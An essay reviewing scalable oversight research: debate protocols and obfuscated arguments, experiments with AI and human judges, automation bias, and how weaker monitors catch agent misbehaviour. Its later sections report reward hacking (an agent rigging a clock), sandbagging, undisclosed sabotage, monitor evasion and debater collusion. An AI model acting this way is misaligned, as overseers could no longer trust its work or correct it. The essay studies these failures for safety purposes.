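Real debaters have limits. Bob may have to run half a trillion steps himself to pick the right half in the first round. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed "doubly-efficient" debates, in which an honest debater needs only modest computation and a dishonest one gains nothing from having far more. But a dishonest debater can also win with what researchers call an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that neither side can find.

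The problem emerged when Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, had people debate physics questions in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Irving said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that Barnes kept finding ways for dishonest debaters to win and changing the rules to stop them, until she found one that no rule change could prevent. The dishonest debater gave a long, complicated argument that was wrong somewhere, though neither debater knew where. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a flaw, and the dishonest one replied that an opponent who knew of a flaw would point to it.

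Someone can know that a flaw exists without being able to find it. For example, a quick test can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides the numbers up to its square root into 1,000 ranges and claims of each one that it contains no factor. Bob runs the test and knows that exactly one of her 1,000 claims is false. But nobody knows a practical way to factor such numbers, so he can only guess which one, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

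In this example the judge could run the test too, but most claims have no such test. A judge who ignores flaws that nobody can locate will accept false claims, but one who takes Bob's word that there is a flaw somewhere will reject true claims as well, because Bob can say the same about any long argument.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a way round this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now gives each smaller claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then has to show that his probabilities are wrong. In the example, Bob can give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor while denying that all 1,000 are free of them. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, which protected her under the old rules but now means she can't improve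 on his estimates and so can't win.

They prove that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computing power as a dishonest opponent, if certain assumptions hold. The most important is that a true claim has a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of the smaller claims are slightly off. A chain of 100 claims that must all be true is not stable. If Bob rates each at 99% instead of 100%, and treats them as independent, he will put the chance that all are true at only 37%. An argument with several separate lines of evidence is more stable.

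Nobody knows how many important claims have stable arguments. The judge still has to get the smallest claims right, and a proof that a winning strategy exists doesn't show that training will find it. Irving, who helped design the method, told 80,000 Hours there is still no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

### When a critic helps

Early experiments with language models gave mixed results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a story the judge couldn't see. Debate raised AI judges' accuracy from 48% to 76% and people's from 60% to 88%. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found that when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and no consistent advantage over having the judge answer directly. Some of the gains in Khan's study therefore probably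 came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which debate helps a judge who can see everything. A strong model solves a problem and argues for its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, says whether the solution is right and why. A weaker model then judges the solution. Consultancy is the same without the critic. In many earlier experiments, a consultant assigned a wrong answer had to argue for it, but here no model has to defend an answer it wouldn't have given.

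The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out from examples how one coloured grid turns into another. Most solutions were right, so a judge could have been fairly accurate by approving everything. The researchers therefore scored the judges separately on wrong and right solutions and averaged the two scores. For wrong solutions the score is

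$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{caught}}{2\times\text{caught}+\text{misses}+\text{false alarms}}$$

and for right solutions the number approved takes the place of the number caught. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that approves all of them scores 0.82 on the right solutions and 0 on the wrong ones, for an average of 0.41.

The last two columns of the table give the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it worked through the problem for itself, according to the researchers' review of transcripts.

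| Strong model and judge | Task | Solved alone (strong model / judge) | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
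| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, but the last two results are indistinguishable from zero. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the safer estimate.

In the three successful pairings, debate cut the judge's miss rate by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy and left the false alarm rate about the same. Reducing misses is more useful for training, because every miss rewards bad work. The critic's objections were often specific enough to check, such as that a program would fail on a particular input. On the programming tasks, the judge still did worse with a second consultant than with a critic.

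Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of merely repeating them. Both conditions held in the three pairings where debate helped, and neither held in the other two. When a critic was present, the gpt-oss judge mostly summarised what each side had said. Five pairings are too few to show which condition matters more, and the three where debate helped also had the most capable models.

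In the two pairings without a gain, the judge alone recognised wrong solutions about as well as the critic did. A model with 4 billion parameters judged the work of one with 35 billion roughly as well as a second copy of the larger model did, possibly because the second copy shared the blind spots of the copy it was checking.

The five strong models solved 60–74% of the problems but judged 76–91% of solutions correctly. This advantage in checking didn't predict where debate would help. Even if checking is easier than doing, a critic adds nothing when the judge can already check as well as the critic can.

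When debate worked, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own, so developers could have got about the same result by asking the critic directly. A weak judge is worth adding when the critic may be lying, but the experiment didn't test that because nobody had trained or told the critics to deceive. The experiment shows that some weak judges can make good use of an honest critic's advice.

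It is also weak evidence about the theory, which relies mostly on the debaters narrowing their disagreement round by round. Here the critic's opening statement accounted for the whole gain, and removing all later replies changed at most 6% of verdicts in the successful pairings. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AI debates break down after a couple of turns because the models' accuracy decays, while people can argue for hours and exchange hundreds of points.

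Programs and puzzles have correct answers, and Elasky and colleagues don't claim that their result extends to less clear-cut work. In early results from Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026), debate was little or no better than a lone judge at detecting sabotaged AI safety research.

### People and AI models judging the same debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that people gained more from debate than most AI models did. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false in each pair, on ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well.

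One topic was supersonic passenger aircraft. Someone who thinks these never existed will tend to believe that US policy in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. Each copy defended its assigned statement in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose between the statements both before and after the debate.

The experiment had 507 participants across five versions. In the basic version, about 90 people each judged one debate alone, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another version, about 80 people heard from a single consultant, who defended the false statement half the time. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, though they became more confident.

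Chance may have made debate look better than it is. The debate group started at 41%, 10 points below the consultancy group. Because people were choosing between two statements, the debate group's score would tend to rise towards 50% even if its members just guessed again. After the experiment the two groups were 9 points apart, which could easily happen by chance with so few people. The study gives some evidence that debate helps people to correct themselves, but weaker evidence that it works better than consultancy.

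A person's confidence after the debate was a useful guide to whether their verdict was right. Across the versions in which people judged debates on the same question, 61% of verdicts were correct. Among verdicts given with confidence of 85 or more out of 100, 75% were correct. These made up only about a quarter of all verdicts, so a scheme that accepted them and escalated the rest would have to send most cases to someone else.

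The AI judges started with much higher accuracy, and most gained little or nothing:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%, about as much as debate did.

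### What the human judges had

People had more to learn from these debates than the AI judges, which had probably seen most of the facts in training. This would also explain why AI judges gained so much in the 2024 experiments with a hidden story, which they couldn't have known in advance.

Carro and colleagues tried to put AI judges in the same position as people by telling them to hold a true or a false belief about each topic. This lowered the judges' accuracy before debate to about 50%. Debate raised accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o, but made little difference to the other three large models. When Claude Sonnet 4 was told to hold the false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debate.

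But a false belief that comes from an instruction differs from an honest mistake, and only the models, not the people in the study, were instructed to be wrong. The prompt told the models to answer from an assigned point of view and also to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons. A model that stuck to the false belief may have been unconvinced, or it may have given the first instruction more weight.

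A lack of room for improvement can't explain all the differences between models either. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started almost level, but GPT-5.2 gained 5.6 points and Sonnet 4 lost 6.3. Carro and colleagues suggest that Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters in ability for debate to help. That seems doubtful, because GPT-5.2 is more capable than Sonnet 4 and still gained. Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2024 that models trained to answer questions directly may not be used to judging arguments.

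How a judge uses arguments may matter more. Gemma knew 72% of the answers before the debates, but afterwards it did about as well as guessing. This would happen if it ignored what it knew and followed whichever side sounded better, and the false side sounded better half the time. Elasky and colleagues' unsuccessful judges also tended to repeat arguments without checking them. Carro and colleagues didn't measure how often their judges checked anything, so this explanation of Gemma's result is a guess.

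Even after the debate, people were right about these statements 58% of the time, while the five larger models were right at least 79% of the time. Any of those models would have been a better judge here, with or without a debate. People might do better by comparison on questions that neither they nor the models can answer beforehand, but all the AI judges in this study knew more than the people did to begin with.

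### Training debaters against a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. The judge's verdict is the reward, and one debater's gain is the other's loss.

Competition can cancel out some of a judge's mistakes. Take again a judge that adds 3 points for a confident tone. An agent trained alone against this judge learns to sound confident and gets the 3 points whether or not its answer is good. Two debaters would both learn to sound confident, so the verdict would depend on the rest of their arguments. But competition doesn't help when only one side can benefit from the mistake, such as when the judge finds the false answer more natural to begin with.

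Two 2026 studies fit this mixed picture. Carro and colleagues credit Kenton and colleagues with the first evidence that training with debate produces less reward hacking than the usual method, in which an AI judge scores answers without hearing an opponent. Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker AI judge and improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Both findings can be true, because an opponent may catch some tricks and miss others.

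Elasky and colleagues' finding that later replies add nothing may not apply to training. They measured only the judge's verdicts on finished debates. A reply that changes no verdict could still help train the debaters, for example by exposing them to a wider range of arguments.

### Systematic errors and juries

A judge who makes few mistakes on average can still be fooled by a debater who knows where those mistakes are. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues raise this problem in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026) for debates that split a claim into smaller and smaller parts. In the trillion-step example, Alice decides what to write at each halfway point, so she has some control over where the false step is. If the judge always misjudges one rare kind of step, she can try to make the false step one of that kind. A judge who is right about 99.99% of steps could then be wrong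 in nearly every debate with a liar.

A majority vote can remove most random mistakes, but not those that all the judges share. Voudouris and colleagues therefore suggest that juries with varied members might make judges harder to exploit.

The results with human judges are encouraging. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts into group votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each person's confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. In a separate version of the experiment, discussing the debate with others did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

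Panels of AI judges did worse, especially when every member was a copy of the same model. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree on an answer cut accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In three-judge discussions that didn't require agreement, copies in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time.

The pattern reversed in panels that mixed several models, where minority judges gave up correct answers 18.7% of the time and wrong ones 25.8% of the time. Discussion also raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. But the researchers also gave the members of mixed panels different personas, so the gain may not come from the mixture of models.

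None of these juries faced the attack that Voudouris and colleagues describe. The debaters had to defend fixed statements and couldn't steer the argument towards a claim that the jury would get wrong. A vote also wouldn't correct mistakes that most people share. One likely source of such mistakes is confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

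In August 2026 Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed scalable oversight at ILIAD III, a conference on AI alignment. Irving had recently become chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligent AI. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), they began by stating beliefs that they expected the other to reject. Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was probably beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

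Yudkowsky had already objected to schemes like debate in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), arguing that people can't play AI systems off against each other once the systems can reason about one another's code well enough to coordinate. Two debaters might then both stay silent about a flaw. Within a single debate, training gives them no reason to do so, because the one that points out the flaw wins. The objection is stronger if both systems have acquired goals that matter more to them than the score.

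Although Irving disagrees with Yudkowsky, he isn't convinced that current methods are good enough. He told 80,000 Hours that AI companies rely on a mix of training models to have good character, having models supervise one another, and watching them closely. He thinks this could work but knows of no strong argument that it will. He also thinks evidence from today's models may not carry over to superintelligent ones, partly because today's models can't yet sustain a long debate.

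Resolution plans to use mathematics and small experiments to look for obstacles, such as obfuscated arguments, before they appear in practice. It would then tell companies which methods fail and which survive. Irving also wants AI development to slow down while people do this work, and he told the interviewer that the right time to slow down is now.

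## How well do people judge experts and machines that know more than they do?

Debate asks people to judge arguments made by systems that know more than they do, a kind of problem philosophers discussed long before AI. Aristotle argues in the *Politics* (book III, chapter 11) that a diner judges a feast better than the cook, just as the person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder. Plato is less confident in the *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether someone can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

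Diners can judge a feast because it is meant to please them. Patients know whether they feel better, but they may not know whether the treatment was the reason or whether another would have worked faster. Work by AI systems often calls for both kinds of judgement. Someone who asks an AI system for a will can say who should inherit the house, but may not know whether the document would stand up in court.

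### Choosing between experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. The novice has no reliable opinions about the subject and no time to become an expert. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias and track records.

A novice usually can't tell whether the claims in an expert's argument are true or how well they support the conclusion. But the novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. Quick, smooth answers are a weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too.

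Agreement from other experts counts only if they did some thinking of their own. Suppose the novice wants to know whether a claim $H$ is true. Write $X$ for the fact that one expert believes it and $Y$ for the fact that a second does. On learning both facts, the novice should multiply the odds that $H$ is true by

$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\text{not }H)}$$

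If each expert believes 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, the first fraction is 4, which raises a novice's confidence from 50% to 80%. If the second expert reached the same view independently, the second fraction is also 4 and confidence rises to 94%. But if the second expert is just as likely to follow the first when the claim is false as when it is true, the second fraction is 1 and confidence stays at 80%, however many such followers are added.

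In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that this principle does not always hold. One reason to doubt it is that people choose which experts to follow. If they choose well, a large following is some evidence that an expert is reliable.

Credentials have a similar weakness. Established experts award them when satisfied that a trainee has learned the field's accepted views, so if those views are wrong, the people they certify are wrong too.

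Novices can often get evidence of bias more easily. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder to spot. If researchers all exaggerate their results to attract funding, for example, they will also support one another's claims.

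Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can check some past answers without expert knowledge, because some questions that only experts can answer in advance become easy later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. This helps only with questions that events settle in time, and a patient choosing between two treatments may never find out what the treatment they didn't choose would have done.

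### Juries and judges

In criminal jury trials, amateurs and a professional hear the same evidence, so their judgments can be compared on a large scale. In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided the cases their juries were deciding, and collected answers for 3,576 trials. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated part of the study with about 300 trials from four places. Both studies counted a hung jury as half a conviction and half an acquittal.

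| | 1950s | 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Both would convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both would acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Only the judge would convict | 19% | 19% |
| Only the jury would convict | 3% | 6% |

Judge and jury agreed in 78% of the earlier trials and 75% of the later ones. If disagreements arose because jurors failed to understand the evidence, they should be more common when the evidence is complex. Eisenberg and colleagues found little sign of this. Judge and jury agreed in 76% of the cases whose evidence the judge considered simple and 81% of those the judge considered moderately complex. Agreement fell to 54% in the most complex cases, but there were only 13.

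Juries seem to differ from judges mainly in wanting stronger evidence before they convict. Among cases that judges considered neither strong nor weak, there were 35 in which only the judge would have convicted and 10 in which only the jury did. Kalven and Zeisel's explanation, which could also be true, was that jurors feel free to act on values outside the law when the evidence is close. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) describes this as "liberation".

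Agreement doesn't show that either party is right. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, calculates that a judge and jury who convicted at these rates without regard to the evidence would still agree 62% of the time. If both are right with probability $a$ and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

$$a^2+(1-a)^2$$

Excluding hung juries, judge and jury agreed in 77% of cases in the later study, which gives an accuracy of about 87%. The earlier study gives 89%. The true figures are probably lower, because judge and jury hear the same misleading witnesses and are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

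Spencer also estimates that judges are slightly more accurate overall but that juries convict a smaller share of innocent defendants. So if convicting an innocent person does much more harm than acquitting a guilty one, juries may make better decisions than judges. These estimates depend on a statistical model, since nobody knows which defendants were guilty. The juries' advantage may also come entirely from their higher threshold for conviction, which a judge could adopt too.

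Jurors also get a lot of help. Lawyers for each side look for flaws in the other's case, and American judges can keep unreliable scientific testimony from the jury. The jury's record is therefore better evidence of what amateurs can do within a carefully designed procedure than of how well a person working alone can check a machine's work.

### People working with AI

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' $g$), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. A follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), found a similar pattern, with a gain of 0.53 and a loss of 0.35. The newer result matters because most of the systems in the 2024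 analysis were not generative AI.

The results depended heavily on who was better at the task. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the 2024 analysis gave a $g$ of +0.46 for tasks at which people were better than the AI and −0.54 for those at which the AI was better. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* gives an example of each:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
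|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

With the hotel reviews, people would have done better to accept every verdict the AI gave. A review is either fake or genuine, so the drop in accuracy from 73% to 69% means that, for every 100 reviews, people changed four more verdicts from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Malone's explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. The arithmetic is consistent with this. If someone who is right 55% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 73% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the person is right in only 31% of the disagreements.

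This is discouraging for anyone who hopes people can correct systems more capable than themselves. Trials with doctors have had similar results. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* describes an earlier trial in which a language model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, although the model did better alone. In another trial, on treatment decisions, the model did help physicians, but physicians using it did no better than the model alone.

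People might do better if they could learn when the AI is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When the AI explained its advice, $g$ was 0.30 with this feedback and −0.31 without it. The 0.30 is uncertain, with a plausible range from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies directly compared people with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies might account for the result.

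People can also contribute more if they decide before they see the AI's answer. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Combined diagnoses from people and AI models were more accurate than those from either alone, because the two made different mistakes. A doctor who reads the AI's diagnosis first may repeat its mistakes.

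### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, and later found it in medicine. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. A doctor makes an error of commission by prescribing the wrong drug on a program's advice, and an error of omission by overlooking a tumour because the program didn't flag it.

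*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. With each mammogram they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
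|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so a test without wrong suggestions would not have shown the value of experience. Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The drop in accuracy may overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because right ones probably helped the radiologists do better than they would have alone. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong advice lowered the accuracy of 223 health professionals significantly below what they achieved without AI.

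According to the same review, people defer to a machine more when its answer is harder to check. An overseer of a more capable system will often find its answers hard to check. Explanations don't reliably help, and they sometimes increase people's trust in wrong answers, which fits the poor results for explanations without feedback.

### Did people catch the model's mistakes?

Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment seemed to show that people could get good answers from a language model they couldn't fully trust. People who could question the model did better than the model alone or people working without it, both on exam questions and on questions about stories too long to read in the time allowed. In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and were less hopeful about the exam results.

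On the exam questions, participants who ended with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with the wrong one. Participants did best when they sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many gave their own answer if they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

That strategy can get more answers right than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody spots a mistake. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and a model is right 65% of the time, both on those questions and on the rest. If the person answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the others, the pair gets 75.5% right. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the pair gets 96.5%. The pair's advantage over the model disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person can.

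The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since people may have had longer conversations because the questions were harder. The explanation also doesn't fit the story questions, where nobody could know the answers beforehand and the length of the conversation had no clear relation to accuracy.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that participants probably couldn't answer themselves. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model's own answers were right 75% of the time.

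In the first experiment, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5. They were right 55% of the time beforehand. Afterwards, those who had only questioned the model were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than if they had always accepted its answer. The rest, who had first read the model's arguments for both answers, were right 73% of the time. Reading both sides seemed to help on questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

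Recchia and colleagues also examined 72 conversations in which participants reached the right answer although the model's own answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer when the participant asked. In 40, the participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both. Looking for contradictions would help much less against a model whose mistakes are consistent with one another, or one that lies well.

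### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

In the second experiment, people had more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they gave their initial view, read an answer and argument from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of questions written by the model to help them check its answer.

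People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, so neither group did better than the model's 75%. Experts who reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

On average, the research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though confidence rose more when the answer was right. One participant who grew more confident in a wrong answer explained that nothing "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias. Confidence in wrong answers still rose in a later group that could earn a $15 bonus for each right answer.

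Finding nothing wrong with an answer can justify more confidence in it, but how much more depends on how likely the search was to expose an error. If a quarter of the model's answers are wrong and research exposes 80% of the errors, an answer that survives has a 6% chance of being wrong, compared with 21% if research exposes only 20% of them. The participants seem to have gained more confidence than their weak searches justified.

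Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that the research was more useful than it had seemed.

If these people's mistakes were independent of the model's, they and the model would agree on about 62% of the questions and be right on 89% of those. An overseer could then accept those answers and escalate the rest. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because some questions are hard for both people and models. Someone who has already read the model's answer also can't provide this independent check.

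The experiments used non-experts, old models and simple forms of help, so they are weak evidence about more elaborate methods such as full debates. They do suggest a harder test for those methods, in which a consultant argues for the answer it prefers. In the usual consultancy experiment, the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time, so trusting it is a bad strategy. A real system will usually be right, and people who believe it will do well until it makes an important mistake. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges do better than reading a leading model's argument for the answer it preferred.

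### What people can still contribute

People's knowledge of what they want stays just as useful as AI systems improve. A system may get better at predicting what a diner will enjoy, but the diner's reaction still determines whether the prediction was right. However, this knowledge covers only what people can experience and understand. A diner can't taste whether the kitchen stored the meat safely, and the human judges in debates about obscure facts could not settle those facts by consulting their own wishes.

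Knowledge of outside facts is a less lasting advantage. If Recchia and colleagues are right about the exam questions, people helped mainly by knowing things the model didn't, and newer models know far more. Some facts will never be in training data, such as what a client said on the phone this morning. But once the user tells the system such a fact, the system can use it too, and the user has no special advantage in judging what follows from it.

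A track record can become more informative over time, as long as the system stays the same and people eventually learn how its work turned out. The experiments with feedback suggest that people can use such a record. But a new model starts without one, and success on tasks that people can check may not carry over to tasks they can't. A good record can also make people careless, which is the effect the ten correct suggestions were meant to have on the radiologists.

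Rare mistakes are also hard to learn from. Someone who learns the outcome of 100 cases and sees no mistakes has good reason to trust the system in similar cases, but has learned nothing about how to recognise when it is wrong.

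## How well do weaker monitors catch misbehaviour in practice?

AI agents produce far more records than people can read, so other AI models do most of the reading, as they did in METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that one leading model typically monitors another. But running the best model on every record is expensive, so companies have a reason to use weaker monitors.

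### Reading an agent's reasoning

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable by reading its actions, its written reasoning or both. Monitorability therefore depends partly on the agent, so changes in agents can make the same monitor less reliable.

Written reasoning can let a weaker model judge a stronger one. In one of METR's test records, an agent that had to recover a scrambled password wrote in its reasoning that it would put a deliberate mistake in its code. Someone who saw only the code would have to work out how the password was scrambled to notice the mistake, and even then couldn't tell whether it was deliberate. A monitor that sees the reasoning only has to understand what the agent wrote.

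This advantage applies to deliberate misconduct but not to honest mistakes. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes among the things a monitor may need to detect, but an agent that doesn't know it has made a mistake won't mention it in its reasoning. The monitor has to find the mistake by checking the work, and that is where being less capable than the agent is the greatest disadvantage.

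Reading an agent's reasoning also helps only if the agent has to write down its plans. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. These models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and because of their design they could not carry out long chains of reasoning without it, so METR thought monitoring the reasoning was likely to work.

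A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitors by acting as a misbehaving AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR believes the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, which correspond to an agent's written reasoning.

AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar results. According to the news site Forkast, monitors that saw only the model's actions were much less reliable than those that saw its reasoning. In 76% of the cases where the model continued an act of sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage but did not disclose it.

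### Tests on labelled transcripts

To measure how much a monitor misses, researchers need records in which they already know what the agent did. METR (2025) built such a collection, MALT, from 10,919 transcripts (step-by-step records) of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. The two main kinds of misconduct it covers are reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than one can).

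The collection has 103 examples of reward hacking that arose without any prompting. METR found hardly any natural sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform in various ways and had another model remove the references to those instructions from the reasoning. METR tested its monitors only on the 2,690 transcripts that people had reviewed, of which 1,014 were harmless.

Each monitor was a general language model with a prompt. It read a transcript in pieces, with the opening messages repeated each time to remind it of the task, and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 10. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false alarm rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

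More capable monitors generally did better in METR's tests, and GPT-5 did best. The highest AUROC for reward hacking (here, the chance that a bad transcript gets a higher score than a good one) was 0.96, while o4-mini, a smaller model, scored between 0.79 and 0.89. However, METR gave every monitor the same prompt and made little effort to improve it, and suspects that this is why monitors based on Claude models did badly. Some of the differences may therefore be due more to the prompt than to capability.

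The smaller monitor also missed obvious misbehaviour. One agent was asked to speed up a program but instead altered the clock so that the measured time was a thousandth of the real time. A comment in the code mentioned the faster clock. o4-mini scored this transcript 0 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers.

Most monitors also gave scores mainly near the top or bottom of the scale, so moving the threshold would change few of their verdicts. GPT-5 used the middle of the scale more than the others.

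Hiding the reasoning from the monitors had little effect on how well they detected reward hacking, since the cheating usually appears in the code. But it made them worse at detecting sandbagging, which may show only in the reasoning. The reward hacking result is less certain because few of those transcripts included any reasoning to hide.

### The same transcripts a year later

Hall and Thompson repeated METR's tests in October 2026. They reused GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5 nano, and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table compares the strongest monitors in each study.

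| Caught at a 5% false alarm rate | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 87% | Nearly all |
| Sandbagging | 78% | About 80% |

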